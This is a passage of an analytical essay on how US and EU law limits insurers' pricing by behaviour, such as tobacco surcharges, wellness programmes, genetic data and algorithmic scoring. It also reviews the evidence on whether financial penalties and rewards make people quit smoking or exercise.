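Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating prediction from decision, and US law on health insurance comes close to doing so. An insurer can predict each customer's costs as accurately as it likes. But when it sells policies to individuals or small employers, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets it vary the premium for only four reasons: the customer's age, where they live, how many people the policy covers and whether they use tobacco. It has to accept everyone who applies, and it can't charge more because of a customer's diagnosis, job or sport, although a life insurer may charge more for all three.

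### The one habit on the list

Under the Act, an insurer may charge a 64-year-old at most three times what it charges a 21-year-old, and a tobacco user at most 1.5 times what it charges a non-user of the same age. Federal rules define a tobacco user as someone who has used tobacco at least four times a week on average over the past six months, excluding religious and ceremonial use, so the man who smokes one cigar a year pays nothing extra.

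Suppose an insurer charges 21-year-old non-smokers $300 a month and applies both ratios in full:

| Age | Non-smoker, per month | Smoker, per month | Extra for smoking, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | $300 | $450 | $1,800 |
| 64 | $900 | $1,350 | $5,400 |

If both customers smoke a packet a day, the older one pays three times as much for the same habit, which is the kind of difference Cappelen and Norheim object to. The insurer could reply that smoking adds more to the older customer's bills, which may well be true, but then part of the surcharge is for being 64.

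Federal tax credits, which help people on lower incomes pay their premiums, don't cover the tobacco surcharge. If a credit of $600 a month reduces the older non-smoker's premium from $900 to $300, the same credit reduces a smoker's from $1,350 to $750. The smoker's premium is 1.5 times the non-smoker's before the credit and 2.5 times after it. States can set a lower cap on the surcharge, and some, including California and New York, ban it.

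In this market, if non-smokers paid 3,000 a year, the skier, the applicant with high cholesterol and the night-shift worker would each pay 3,000 too, whatever the model predicted. The smoker would pay at most 4,500, although he is expected to cost 6,000. A luck egalitarian would approve of charging nothing extra for high cholesterol but might question why the skier pays nothing extra either. Cavallero would probably see a similarity to his half-metered town, where people whose risks are easy to see pay for them and everyone else shares the cost of theirs.

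### Wellness programmes at work

Large employers' health plans come under different rules. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 forbids a plan from charging one employee more than another because of a health factor, and the regulations count taking part in sports such as skiing as a health factor. But they also let a plan refuse to pay for injuries from dangerous sports. So an employer's plan might be unable to charge the skier more, yet be allowed to leave him with the whole bill for a fall. The luck egalitarian argument, however, supports a surcharge better than it supports a refusal of care.

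Congress made an exception for wellness programmes, which give employees a discount for healthy behaviour or good test results. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026) sets out the conditions. If the discount depends on a result, such as not smoking or reaching a target on a blood test, employees must have a chance to earn it at least once a year. The programme must have a reasonable chance of improving health, and an employer can't use it to disguise discrimination against the sick. The discount can be up to 30 per cent of the total cost of covering one employee, or 50 per cent if the programme is meant to reduce tobacco use.

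The total cost includes the employer's share, so these caps are higher than they look. If covering one employee costs $9,000 a year, and employees normally pay $2,000 of that, a smoker may have to pay another $4,500, which would more than triple his contribution.

An employee who misses the target must be able to earn the full discount in another way, which the rules call a *reasonable alternative standard*. For a smoker, this is usually a course on how to quit. In one arrangement that the departments described in 2014, a smoker who completes the course avoids the surcharge even if he keeps smoking. This is a modest version of the "Golden Opportunity" that De Marco and colleagues proposed. It also avoids most of Shaw's worry about judging excuses, because an employer can check attendance without asking why somebody still smokes.

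However, the exception also covers traits that people did not choose. An employer can set a cholesterol target that an employee with inherited high cholesterol may miss however well she eats. In the example above, her plan could then charge her up to $2,700 more unless she met an alternative standard, perhaps one based on her doctor's advice. She can avoid the charge, but only by making an effort that most of her colleagues don't have to make.

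People who buy their own policies have no such alternative, because the exception covers only group plans. Congress authorised a trial for individual policies in ten states, but no state has applied to take part.

Some consumer groups think incentives of this size amount to pressure. A separate law, the Americans with Disabilities Act, requires medical tests in a wellness programme to be voluntary, and AARP, which represents older Americans, argued in court that a test isn't voluntary if an employee stands to lose thousands of dollars by refusing it. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the government hadn't adequately explained why a 30 per cent incentive left people free to refuse, and later struck out that part of the rules from the start of 2019. An employer that tests blood for nicotine therefore runs a legal risk that it can avoid by asking employees whether they smoke.

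### Eighty lawsuits over a refund

Since autumn 2024, employees have filed more than 80 lawsuits against employers that charge tobacco users extra, over 30 of them since January 2026, according to the benefits law firm Groom Law Group. The main dispute is what an employer owes someone who completes a course on quitting tobacco partway through the year.

Marriott, for example, charges $15 a week, according to Law360's *Marriott Gets Trim Of Worker's Tobacco Health Fee Suit*. That is $780 a year, so an employee who finished a course after 26 weeks would already have paid $390. In most of the suits, the plaintiffs argue that the employer must refund this money because the law entitles everyone who meets the alternative standard to the "full reward". The departments took this view in the introduction to their 2013 regulations. They wrote that if an employee met the standard on 1 April, the plan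 had to provide the discount for January, February and March as well. Employers answer that the regulations themselves don't mention back payments.

Whether an employee should get back the surcharge for earlier months ought to depend on what the surcharge is for. If it is a charge for smoking, an employee who smoked until June has no obvious claim to a refund for January. If it is a charge for turning down help to quit, an employee who accepted that help at a reasonable time has done nothing to be charged for. The rules seem closer to the second, since an employee who completes the course can keep smoking without paying the surcharge.

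Judges disagree about how to read the statute. In April 2025 a federal judge in Missouri let a suit against the catering company Compass Group go ahead, reading "full reward" to mean a discount for the whole year. Groom Law Group reported that the judge also questioned whether employers may impose surcharges at all, since the statute refers to "premium discounts or rebates". That doubt seems hard to defend, because the statute also lists "the absence of a surcharge" among the permitted rewards.

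Employers did better on 22 July 2026, when judges in New Jersey and Minnesota dismissed suits against Campbell Soup and Target. *Seeing Through the Smoke* (Camp, Wozniak and Perkowski, 2026) explains the rulings from the employers' side. The Campbell employee had paid the surcharge but never tried to take the course, so the judge held that he couldn't sue over the lack of a refund because it hadn't caused his loss. The judge also took "full" to mean that someone who completes the course must get as large a discount as a non-smoker, not that the employer must return earlier payments. The Target ruling helps employers less on this point, because the judge found that Target's plan already provided for refunds.

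Both judges also rejected a rule in the 2013 regulations requiring employers to tell employees that the plan will accommodate their own doctor's recommendations. The statute doesn't mention this notice, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to government agencies.

Groom Law Group presents these dismissals, and a partial one in Texas, as part of a growing trend. But soon afterwards another judge in Missouri let a similar suit proceed. Mealey's reports in *Mix Of Dismissal Rulings Continues In Wave Of Tobacco Surcharge Cases* (2026) that, up to 29 July, defendants had won outright in only about a quarter of the rulings on motions to dismiss these cases. Part of the Marriott suit is going ahead. So is a suit against Goodyear, where an Ohio judge refused to reconsider the company's bid to have the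 case dismissed, according to Law360's *Goodyear Can't Get Redo On Toss Bid In Nicotine Fee Suit*.

On 26 August 2026 the three departments said that, until they issue further guidance, they won't act against a plan that gives the discount only from the date when the employee meets the alternative standard. They still expect employers to mention the doctor's recommendations, though two judges had just held that the statute doesn't require it. The departments' decision doesn't stop employees from suing, as a Home Depot employee did in November, according to Levine (2026) in *Home Depot Tobacco Surcharge Lawsuit*.

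Four early settlements paid employees between 35 and 62 per cent of the surcharges, or roughly $330 to $580 each. Mealey's (2026) reported that an Illinois judge gave preliminary approval in September 2026 to another settlement, worth $8.95 million. Appeals are pending in four federal circuits, and Groom Law Group expects decisions in 2027.

Some of the suits also concern where the surcharge money goes. The Target employees argued that the company should have used it to lower other members' premiums. The judge said they couldn't sue over this because, as tobacco users, they wouldn't have gained from it. This may be sound law, but the moral case for the surcharge depends on how the money is used. Luck egalitarians would charge the smoker so that his colleagues don't have to pay for his choices. If an employer uses the surcharge to reduce its own contribution instead, his colleagues pay as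 much as before.

### Life insurance, disability insurance and genes

The law doesn't limit life insurers to a short list of reasons for charging people more, or disability insurers, which replace part of people's income if they become too ill to work. State laws forbid both from discriminating unfairly, but this ban has traditionally required only that they treat people with the same risk alike, which is close to actuarial fairness. A life insurer might charge the skier an extra $2.50 a year for each $1,000 of cover, or $1,250 a year on a $500,000 policy. A disability insurer would ask the night-shift worker about her job, because occupation is one of the main factors it uses to set prices.

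Rules on genetic information also vary by place and type of insurance. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops US health insurers from using genetic tests or family medical history to set premiums or refuse cover. It doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida extended the protection to those policies in 2020, but only for people without a diagnosis. UK insurers have agreed with the government to ask for a predictive genetic test result only when someone who has been tested for Huntington's disease applies for more than £500,000 of life cover.

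These rules would do little for the applicant with inherited high cholesterol. A cholesterol reading isn't a genetic test under the federal regulations, and Florida's law no longer protects the applicant once a doctor has diagnosed the condition. A life insurer can therefore charge more for the gene's effects without using a genetic test. The applicant is safer in health insurance, mainly because the Affordable Care Act stops insurers from charging individual customers more for any medical condition, inherited or not.

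### State rules on insurers' algorithms

Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating the data that insurers use. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out how life, car and health insurers must manage such data and algorithms. It covers data used to establish "lifestyle indicators", including purchasing habits, social media habits, location and readings from connected devices. The Casualty Actuarial Society points out that the regulation therefore covers car insurance priced on recorded driving.

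The regulation doesn't ban any of this data. Insurers must make sure it is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose, keep an inventory of their models, check for racial discrimination and correct any they find. If they use the data to decide against a customer, they must give that customer enough information to take meaningful action. Car and health insurers had to comply fully by July 2026.

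The statute's definition of unfair discrimination gives insurers considerable latitude. Roughly, a model is unfair if it disadvantages a protected group more than the group's link with the insurer's costs can reasonably explain. Suppose a model built on shopping records leads Black customers to pay $400 a year more on average than white customers. The insurer has a defence if their claims are also $400 higher, but if their claims are only $150 higher, it has to explain the other $250.

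Insurers' trade bodies, such as the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, have long objected to tests that compare prices between racial groups, arguing that they conflict with pricing by risk. The example of the day and night workers shows that such tests can conflict with it. But Colorado's definition allows for differences in cost, so the objection is much weaker there than it would be against a rule that required equal averages.

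Colorado also has a new general law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that businesses had attacked as too burdensome. Companies that use software to influence important decisions must tell people beforehand. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain it in plain language within 30 days and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can change it. People can ask to correct false data, but not predictions or scores. If the night-shift worker were wrongly recorded as having stopped cycling, she could have that corrected, but not the forecast that she will become obese.

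She couldn't use this law against her insurer, because it treats insurers subject to the 2021 statute as already complying when they sell insurance. Someone whose loan application is rejected may therefore get a fuller explanation than someone whose premium doubles, unless the state's insurance commissioner uses a new power under the law to write rules on what insurers must tell customers.

Business and advocacy groups have both criticised the attorney general's draft rules under the bill. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that some provisions go beyond the statute and that businesses need at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules appear. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked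 for stronger rules.

Other states rely more on guidance. About half have adopted a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI. New York's regulator told insurers in 2024 to give customers specific reasons when they refuse cover or charge more because of such data. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed that insurers should keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and have a way to halt unauthorised actions by an AI system (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

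### Where the data came from

In the European Union, national laws determine the reasons for which a health insurer may charge more, and they differ widely. Dutch insurers must charge everybody the same price for the same basic policy, whereas private health insurers in Germany assess applicants' health. But the EU's AI Act bans *social scoring*, and this ban can apply to an insurer's prices.

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act bans some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It covers private companies as well as governments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that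 an insurer is still covered if it buys the score from another firm, or if an employee approves each price but the score plays a significant part in the decision.

Two examples in the European Commission's guidelines show where it draws the line for insurance:

| | Life insurance | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Spending and other financial information from a bank | Speeding and other unsafe driving, recorded in the car |
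| Link with the insured risk | Unrelated to eligibility for life cover | Raises the chance of an accident |
| What the insurer does | Refuses cover or charges more | Charges more |
| The Commission's view | Prohibited | Allowed, if the increase is proportionate to the risky driving |

The life insurance example is stricter than it may seem, because bank records could well help to predict when people will die. They show who buys cigarettes and who is short of money. An insurer relying on actuarial fairness would treat any improvement in prediction as a reason to use them. The Commission looks instead at whether the data are properly connected to the purpose, and people who pay for groceries by card don't expect a life insurer to look at their purchases.

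It is harder to say whether health insurers may use shopping records. An insurer that charged extra for buying a cholesterol-lowering spread could say that diet affects health, so the data are relevant. A customer could answer that the shop collected the data to sell groceries. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and treat people's reasonable expectations as important, which seems to favour the customer. The insurer would have a stronger case if the customer had agreed to share the data for this purpose, as drivers do when they accept a recorder in the car. But such agreement can be weak if everyone who refuses pays more, as Peppet's unravelling shows.

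The night-shift worker might also have a complaint, because the ban covers predicted characteristics and requires treatment to be proportionate to behaviour. If her insurer says the extra 3,000 euros is for the bad eating it predicts, she can reply that no surcharge is proportionate to behaviour that hasn't happened. The insurer would probably say it is only pricing her risk, and the guidelines leave room for insurance risk scoring that has a clear purpose and complies with other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under the ban, so insurers and customers have little guidance beyond the Commission's examples.

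### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

AI pricing not covered by the ban may still count as *high-risk* under the Act. This category includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check data quality and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Insurers will have to assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights before they first use them. These duties do not cap prices or forbid insurers to charge for a habit.

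The Commission's original proposal in 2021 left insurance off the high-risk list. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, wanted it included, while Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, argued that existing insurance law was enough. The consumer groups largely won, but the amendment of July 2026 postponed the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Until then, customers have to rely mostly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Exceptions apply, for example, when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then normally ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. An insurer can generally use health data in such a decision only with explicit consent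 or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Companies used to be able to avoid this easily. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, while the banks could say they didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the scores. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. So if a data firm sells an insurer the prediction that the smoker will cost 6,000 euros, and the insurer nearly always charges what the firm predicts, the data firm may also be accountable to the smoker.

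A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, affects what the smoker can find out. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court held that she had a right to learn the procedure and principles that the software had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be. If the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

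An insurer might therefore tell the smoker that the model would have predicted 4,000 euros for a non-smoker with otherwise identical data. This would help explain the price, and he could check that the data about him were right. But it wouldn't show that smoking costs the insurer 2,000 euros a year, since part of the difference may come from the jobs that smokers tend to have.

### Four tests, applied differently

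These laws use similar tests, but they don't agree on what passes:

| Test | US health insurance | Colorado's insurance regulation | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reason relevant? | Individual policies: only the four listed reasons | Data must be relevant to their purpose | Data must not come from an unrelated setting |
| Is the charge proportionate? | Fixed caps | No cap | Under the social scoring ban, in proportion to the behaviour |
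| Is there a way out? | An alternative standard, in employers' plans | None required | Human intervention in some automated decisions |
| Does the customer get an explanation? | Employers must disclose the alternative | Enough information to act on | How the software used their data |

Insurance laws differ most on whether an accurate prediction justifies a price. For a US life insurer, it usually does. A US health insurer selling to individuals can base prices on a fact only if it is on the law's list of permitted factors, however accurately it predicts costs. In Europe, accuracy isn't always enough even in life insurance. In the *Test-Achats* case in 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, although women live longer on average.

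A "way out" can also mean either human review or a course on quitting, and a fair scheme would need both. Human review helps a customer if the software has made a mistake, but not a smoker whose file is correct. A course on quitting gives that smoker a way to lower his price, but it won't help someone whose employer has wrongly recorded him as a smoker.

The fixed US caps are easy to apply, but they need not match what a habit costs. If non-smokers pay 3,000 a year and smoking adds 1,000 to the average smoker's bills, the federal limit still allows a surcharge of 1,500. If smoking adds 2,500, the other members have to cover the remaining 1,000. The European test of proportion could be more accurate, but only if regulators ask insurers for evidence of the costs that the behaviour itself causes.

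## Whether financial penalties change behaviour

Virginia's legislature voted in 2022 to ban tobacco surcharges on health insurance, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill. According to *Are smokers unable to afford insurance under the ACA?*, he worried that non-smokers would pay more and that smokers would lose a possible reason to quit. Whether non-smokers should pay more is a question of fairness, but researchers have tested whether surcharges make people quit.

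### An argument without desert

One argument for a penalty is that the incentive it creates prevents enough harm without imposing too great a burden. This argument does not depend on what smokers deserve, so even someone who denies free will can accept it, since people may respond to prices whether or not they have free will.

Judging charges by whether they change behaviour can lead to very different conclusions from luck egalitarianism. If a skier would pay an extra 4,000 euros and keep skiing, the charge prevents no falls. If a smoker who began at 14 would quit to save 300 euros, that is a reason to charge him 300 euros but not 3,000, even if he had little choice when he started. Offering him 300 euros to quit might work just as well.

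Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 smokers an extra 600 euros a year, which leads 50 to quit smoking and 40 to drop their insurance. The other 910 pay a total of 546,000 euros. Someone who defends the charge as an incentive can't count this money as a benefit in itself, because other members gain only what the smokers lose. If the smokers are poorer than the other members, the transfer probably does some harm. The insurer has to show that getting 50 people to quit is worth leaving 40 without cover. It also has to explain to the 910 why they should pay to give other people a reason to quit.

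A surcharge can only work if the smoker knows that smoking raises his premium, is able to quit, and doesn't drop his cover instead. None of these conditions is certain to hold. *Tobacco use and health insurance literacy among vulnerable populations* warns that tobacco users who don't understand insurance well may struggle to choose a suitable plan. Some smokers also get little help to quit. *Nearly Half Of Small Employers Using Tobacco Surcharges* found that 16.2 per cent of small US employers charged tobacco users extra, and 47 per cent of those offered no counselling on how to stop.

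### What the tobacco surcharge did

Friedman, Schpero and Busch (2016), in *Tobacco Surcharges, Health Insurance Coverage, and Smoking Cessation*, studied the US insurance marketplaces in 2014, their first year. They used survey answers from 206,952 adults on low and middle incomes, grouped by the typical tobacco surcharge where they lived. More people had insurance once the marketplaces opened, so the researchers tested whether smokers' gains in coverage were smaller, relative to non-smokers' gains, where surcharges were higher.

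Smokers' gains in insurance coverage were 4.3 percentage points smaller in places where the typical surcharge was between 10 and 30 per cent than in places with no surcharge, and 11.6 points smaller where it was 30 per cent or more. The smaller estimate is less certain. The effect was strongest among people under 40, which is bad for an insurance pool because younger smokers usually cost less than older ones.

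The surcharges didn't seem to make people quit. Among 48,942 people who had recently smoked, those facing medium or high surcharges were no more likely to stop than those facing none. Where the surcharge was below 10 per cent, the quitting rate was 5.6 percentage points lower. This may be due to chance, but small penalties do sometimes backfire. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for staying away longer. A smoker who pays a small surcharge might similarly feel that he has paid what he owes for smoking.

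Obamacare's surcharge made insurance much more expensive for some low-income smokers, which helps explain why some went without it. HeraldNet's *Obamacare’s surcharge for smokers may have backfired* gives the example of a 49-year-old earning one and a half times the poverty level, who would have paid $60 a month after his tax credit as a non-smoker. The median surcharge added $70, which the credit didn't cover. The Commonwealth Fund calculated that smoking could nearly quadruple the price for someone earning about $17,000 a year, from about $700 a year. Friedman told ThinkAdvisor (2016) that insurers can't shift costs to smokers who never buy a policy. Smokers without insurance also lose help with quitting. According to *Smoking, Mental Illness, and Public Health*, most private plans have to pay for counselling, medication and at least two attempts to quit each year.

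Later studies mostly link tobacco surcharges to lower enrolment. *State policies limiting premium surcharges for tobacco* (Kaplan and Kaplan, 2020) found that letting insurers add a surcharge reduced coverage among smokers by 4 percentage points. Where surcharges existed, each extra 10 points was associated with a further 3.4-point drop in coverage. HealthPayerIntelligence's *Tobacco Surcharge May Limit Affordable Care Act Enrollment* describes a study of later marketplace data, which suggested that lower surcharges might also lead non-smokers whose relatives smoke to enrol.

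*Trends over time in enrollment in non-group health insurance plans* (Pesko, Maclean and colleagues, 2017) found no link between the size of the surcharge and either enrolment or smoking. But the study had to compare 35 state totals, which is a much less sensitive test than comparing hundreds of thousands of individuals.

Youngkin changed his mind and signed a ban on tobacco surcharges in Virginia for 2024 and 2025. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Effect of the Elimination of the Tobacco Surcharge* (2026) found that new enrolments rose by 21.7 per cent between those two years. They rose in 108 localities, exactly half of which had above-average smoking rates. However, there was no surcharge in either year, so the increase doesn't show the effect of abolishing it. The state allowed surcharges again in 2026 and will ban them permanently from 2027.

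Few smokers have faced a surcharge near the legal maximum. *Most exchange plans charge lower tobacco surcharges than allowed* (2014) put the median surcharge at only 10 per cent. A much larger surcharge might persuade more people to quit, but the enrolment studies suggest it would also leave more smokers uninsured.

### Healthy people sign up for wellness programmes

Employers often pay staff to take part in wellness programmes, hoping to lower their medical bills. Two large randomised trials have tested this.

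Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker tested a workplace wellness programme at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse stores. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) compares 20 randomly chosen sites that got the programme with 140 that didn't, covering 32,974 employees. Dietitians taught courses on food, exercise and stress, and employees typically earned a $25 gift card for finishing one. Full-time staff earned about $25,000 a year on average, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, so the gift card was not a trivial reward.

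After 18 months, 69.8 per cent of employees at the sites with the programme said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9 per cent at sites without it. More also said they were managing their weight. But the programme had no significant effect on their measured weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending or absences from work. The results after three years were much the same, according to MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement* (2021). Only about 28 per cent of staff at the sites with the programme had completed at least one course, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering such a programme than of completing it.

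Jones, Molitor and Reif ran the other trial, described in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, at the University of Illinois. They randomly chose 3,300 employees to be offered a wellness programme and 1,534 to go without it. Those offered the programme could earn between $50 and $650 over two years for completing health checks, questionnaires and classes. In the year before it began, those who later completed the first health check and questionnaire had spent $1,384 less on medical care than those who didn't.

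Because of the random assignment, Jones and colleagues could work out what a less careful study would have concluded. The middle column below compares people who took part with people who had the offer but didn't. The last column uses the random assignment to estimate what taking part changed:

| First-year result | Participants compared with non-participants | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|
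| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
| Campus gym visits per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Ran in a local race | 5.9 points more likely | 0.3 points more likely |

None of the effects in the last column differs reliably from zero. The programme attracted people who already ran and used the gym, but it didn't get more people to do so. Only two of 42 outcomes changed in the first year: more employees had had a health screening, and more thought management cared about their health. Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, found no significant change in measured health after two years either.

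The same problem affects Vitality's figure of 4 per cent lower claims costs, since the clients who engaged with its programme may differ from those who didn't.

An employer could still profit from a programme that changes nobody's behaviour. Jones and colleagues calculated that the programme they studied would pay for itself if it raised the share of staff resembling its participants by 4.3 percentage points, because such people cost less to insure. They found no sign that the programme helped to retain these people, though it might help to recruit them. Participants were also less likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter of staff. An employer that rewards participation with cheaper insurance may therefore shift costs onto poorer and sicker staff while appearing to encourage good habits.

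These trials don't rule out an effect from larger sums. They tested modest rewards for taking part, whereas US law lets some employers charge thousands of dollars for missing a health target. But J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois* reports that doubling the reward for the health check from $100 to $200 raised completion only from 59 to 63 per cent.

### Paying people to quit

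Payments to smokers work better when they depend on quitting. In 2009 Kevin Volpp and colleagues published a trial with 878 smokers at a large American company. All of them got information about courses on quitting, and about half, chosen at random, could also earn up to $750, most of it for passing tests that showed they had stopped. After 9 or 12 months, 14.7 per cent of the smokers with the offer had quit, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. About six months later the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. Because the groups were random, the difference can be attributed to the money. But by the later date more than 90 per cent of those offered it were still smoking or had started again.

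The American Heart Association's *Tobacco Surcharge Policy Statement* suggests that, under certain assumptions, a surcharge should work at least as well as a reward, but says there is very little data on surcharges themselves.

A trial that Scott Halpern and colleagues published in 2015 shows why rewards and penalties may differ in their effects. Some smokers were offered about $800 for quitting. Others were offered a scheme in which they put down $150 of their own money and got it back, along with $650, only if they quit. Ninety per cent of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 14 per cent of those offered the deposit scheme. Six months later, 15.7 per cent of everyone offered the reward had quit, compared with 10.2 per cent of those offered the deposit scheme and 6 per cent of those offered neither. Among people who would have accepted either offer, however, the deposit worked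 better. The threat of a loss does seem to be powerful, but most people will avoid it if they can, and smokers can avoid an insurance surcharge by going uninsured.

Volunteers for such trials may also be unusually keen to quit. In 2018 Halpern's team reported on a trial of 6,006 employees, enrolled automatically unless they objected. Only 0.5 per cent of those offered free quitting aids stopped smoking for six months. Adding a $600 reward raised this to 2 per cent, and putting $600 in an account that smokers would lose if they didn't quit raised it to 2.9 per cent. An insurer that charges every smoker deals with a group much more like these employees than like volunteers.

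### Watches and driving monitors

Vitality has also offered members an Apple Watch for a small first payment, with monthly instalments that fall as they exercise more. RAND Europe studied this offer for the company in 2018 and linked it to about 34 per cent more recorded activity than Vitality's ordinary rewards. Members chose whether to take the watch, so some may have been planning to exercise more anyway. The study measured activity rather than medical bills, and the wellness trials show that people can report better habits without their medical bills falling.

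The evidence from car insurance is better. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer that offered customers a possible later discount if they accepted a short period of tracking. The data covered more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016 (NBER, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*). Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as in Illinois. But the drivers who signed up also became 30 per cent safer while the insurer was monitoring them.

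Driving may be easier to change than weight or smoking. A driver knows that the device records hard braking, can brake more gently on the next journey, and may learn within months how much money this has saved. The savings can also be large. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* mentions discounts of up to 30 or 40 per cent, although some drivers get nothing. This does not show that people drive more safely once the tracking ends.

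### Taxing the cigarette instead

A government that wants people to smoke less can tax tobacco without making predictions about individuals. *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* links higher cigarette taxes in the United States with more quitting. The World Health Organization estimates that when taxes raise the price of tobacco by 10 per cent, consumption falls by about 4 per cent in rich countries and 5 per cent in poorer ones.

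A tax also gives smokers a reason to cut down. At 8.20 euros a packet, someone who goes from 20 cigarettes a day to 10 saves about 1,500 euros a year. But he would have to stop smoking to avoid a flat surcharge of 3,000 euros, because the US rules would count him as a tobacco user at 10 cigarettes a day as well as at 20.

Taxes can also change what companies sell. In 2018 the United Kingdom introduced a levy on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, which gave manufacturers a reason to use less. In a study by Peter Scarborough and colleagues, 15 per cent of drinks were over the threshold by early 2019, compared with an estimate of about 49 per cent without the levy. Customers who kept buying a reformulated drink consumed less sugar even if they had never heard of the levy, an effect that a surcharge on their health insurance could not achieve so directly.

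To charge people more for their behaviour, an insurer has to learn about it through a form, a nicotine test or a predictive model, whereas a shop can collect a tax without knowing the buyer's name. Even people who like tracking their own health may not want insurers involved. Weinberger, Baumann and Maia (2025), in *Self-monitoring of health*, interviewed 21 users of health trackers in Germany, mostly well educated and comfortable with technology. They generally preferred to share their data with researchers rather than with companies or insurers, and some worried about being pressured to behave in certain ways.

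Tobacco taxes are hard on poor smokers, who spend a larger share of their income on cigarettes. But if poorer people respond more strongly to the price, they also gain more of the health benefit. After Mexico taxed sugary drinks in 2014, M. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues found that purchases fell by 5.5 per cent in the first year and 9.7 per cent in the second, with the largest falls in the poorest households. A poor smoker who can't quit may be no better off, but he pays the tax a packet at a time and keeps his health cover, while an insurance surcharge can cause him to lose it. The Conversation also contrasts making cigarettes less affordable with making health insurance unaffordable.

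For smoking and sugary drinks, a tax looks better than a personal surcharge on all three counts. But it has weaknesses, including smuggling, and it can't be applied to inactivity. Tracking people's activity is more promising there, if insurers can show that it improves health as well as step counts.

### When a prediction changes the data

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. An insurer that charges people according to their predicted costs wants its predictions to have this effect, because a smoker who quits will cost less than predicted. But people can also change the data used to make the prediction without changing their actual risk.

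Smokers can avoid a surcharge on their health insurance by hiding that they smoke. On HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, Pesko and colleagues found that the share of customers who said they used tobacco fell from 7.3 to 5.5 per cent between 2014 and 2016. But in a separate national survey, 13.2 per cent of people with marketplace insurance said they smoked in 2014, and 14.8 per cent did in 2015. Many smokers probably told the truth in the survey but lied to their insurer. They risked little by lying, because an insurer that finds out can backdate the surcharge to the start of the plan year but can't cancel the policy, according to KFF's *Marketplace Health Plans and Premiums* (2024).

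In 2024, about 1.4 per cent of HealthCare.gov customers (221,310 of about 16 million) paid the tobacco surcharge, while about one in ten American adults smoked. Some insurers don't charge it and some customers are children, so the gap isn't entirely due to people lying about smoking.

Lies like these also make the model less accurate. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 members smoke and cost 5,000 euros each, while the other 800 cost 2,500 each. If 100 smokers say they don't smoke, the average cost of the 900 declared non-smokers rises to about 2,780 euros. A model trained on these records will estimate the difference in cost between smokers and non-smokers at about 2,220 euros instead of 2,500. Non-smokers will then pay more, and only the smokers who admit to smoking will pay a surcharge.

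Pesko and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a smoker who has lied to his insurer will avoid asking his doctor for help to quit, because the bill for counselling could reveal that he smokes. The surcharge would then discourage quitting, which it was supposed to encourage.

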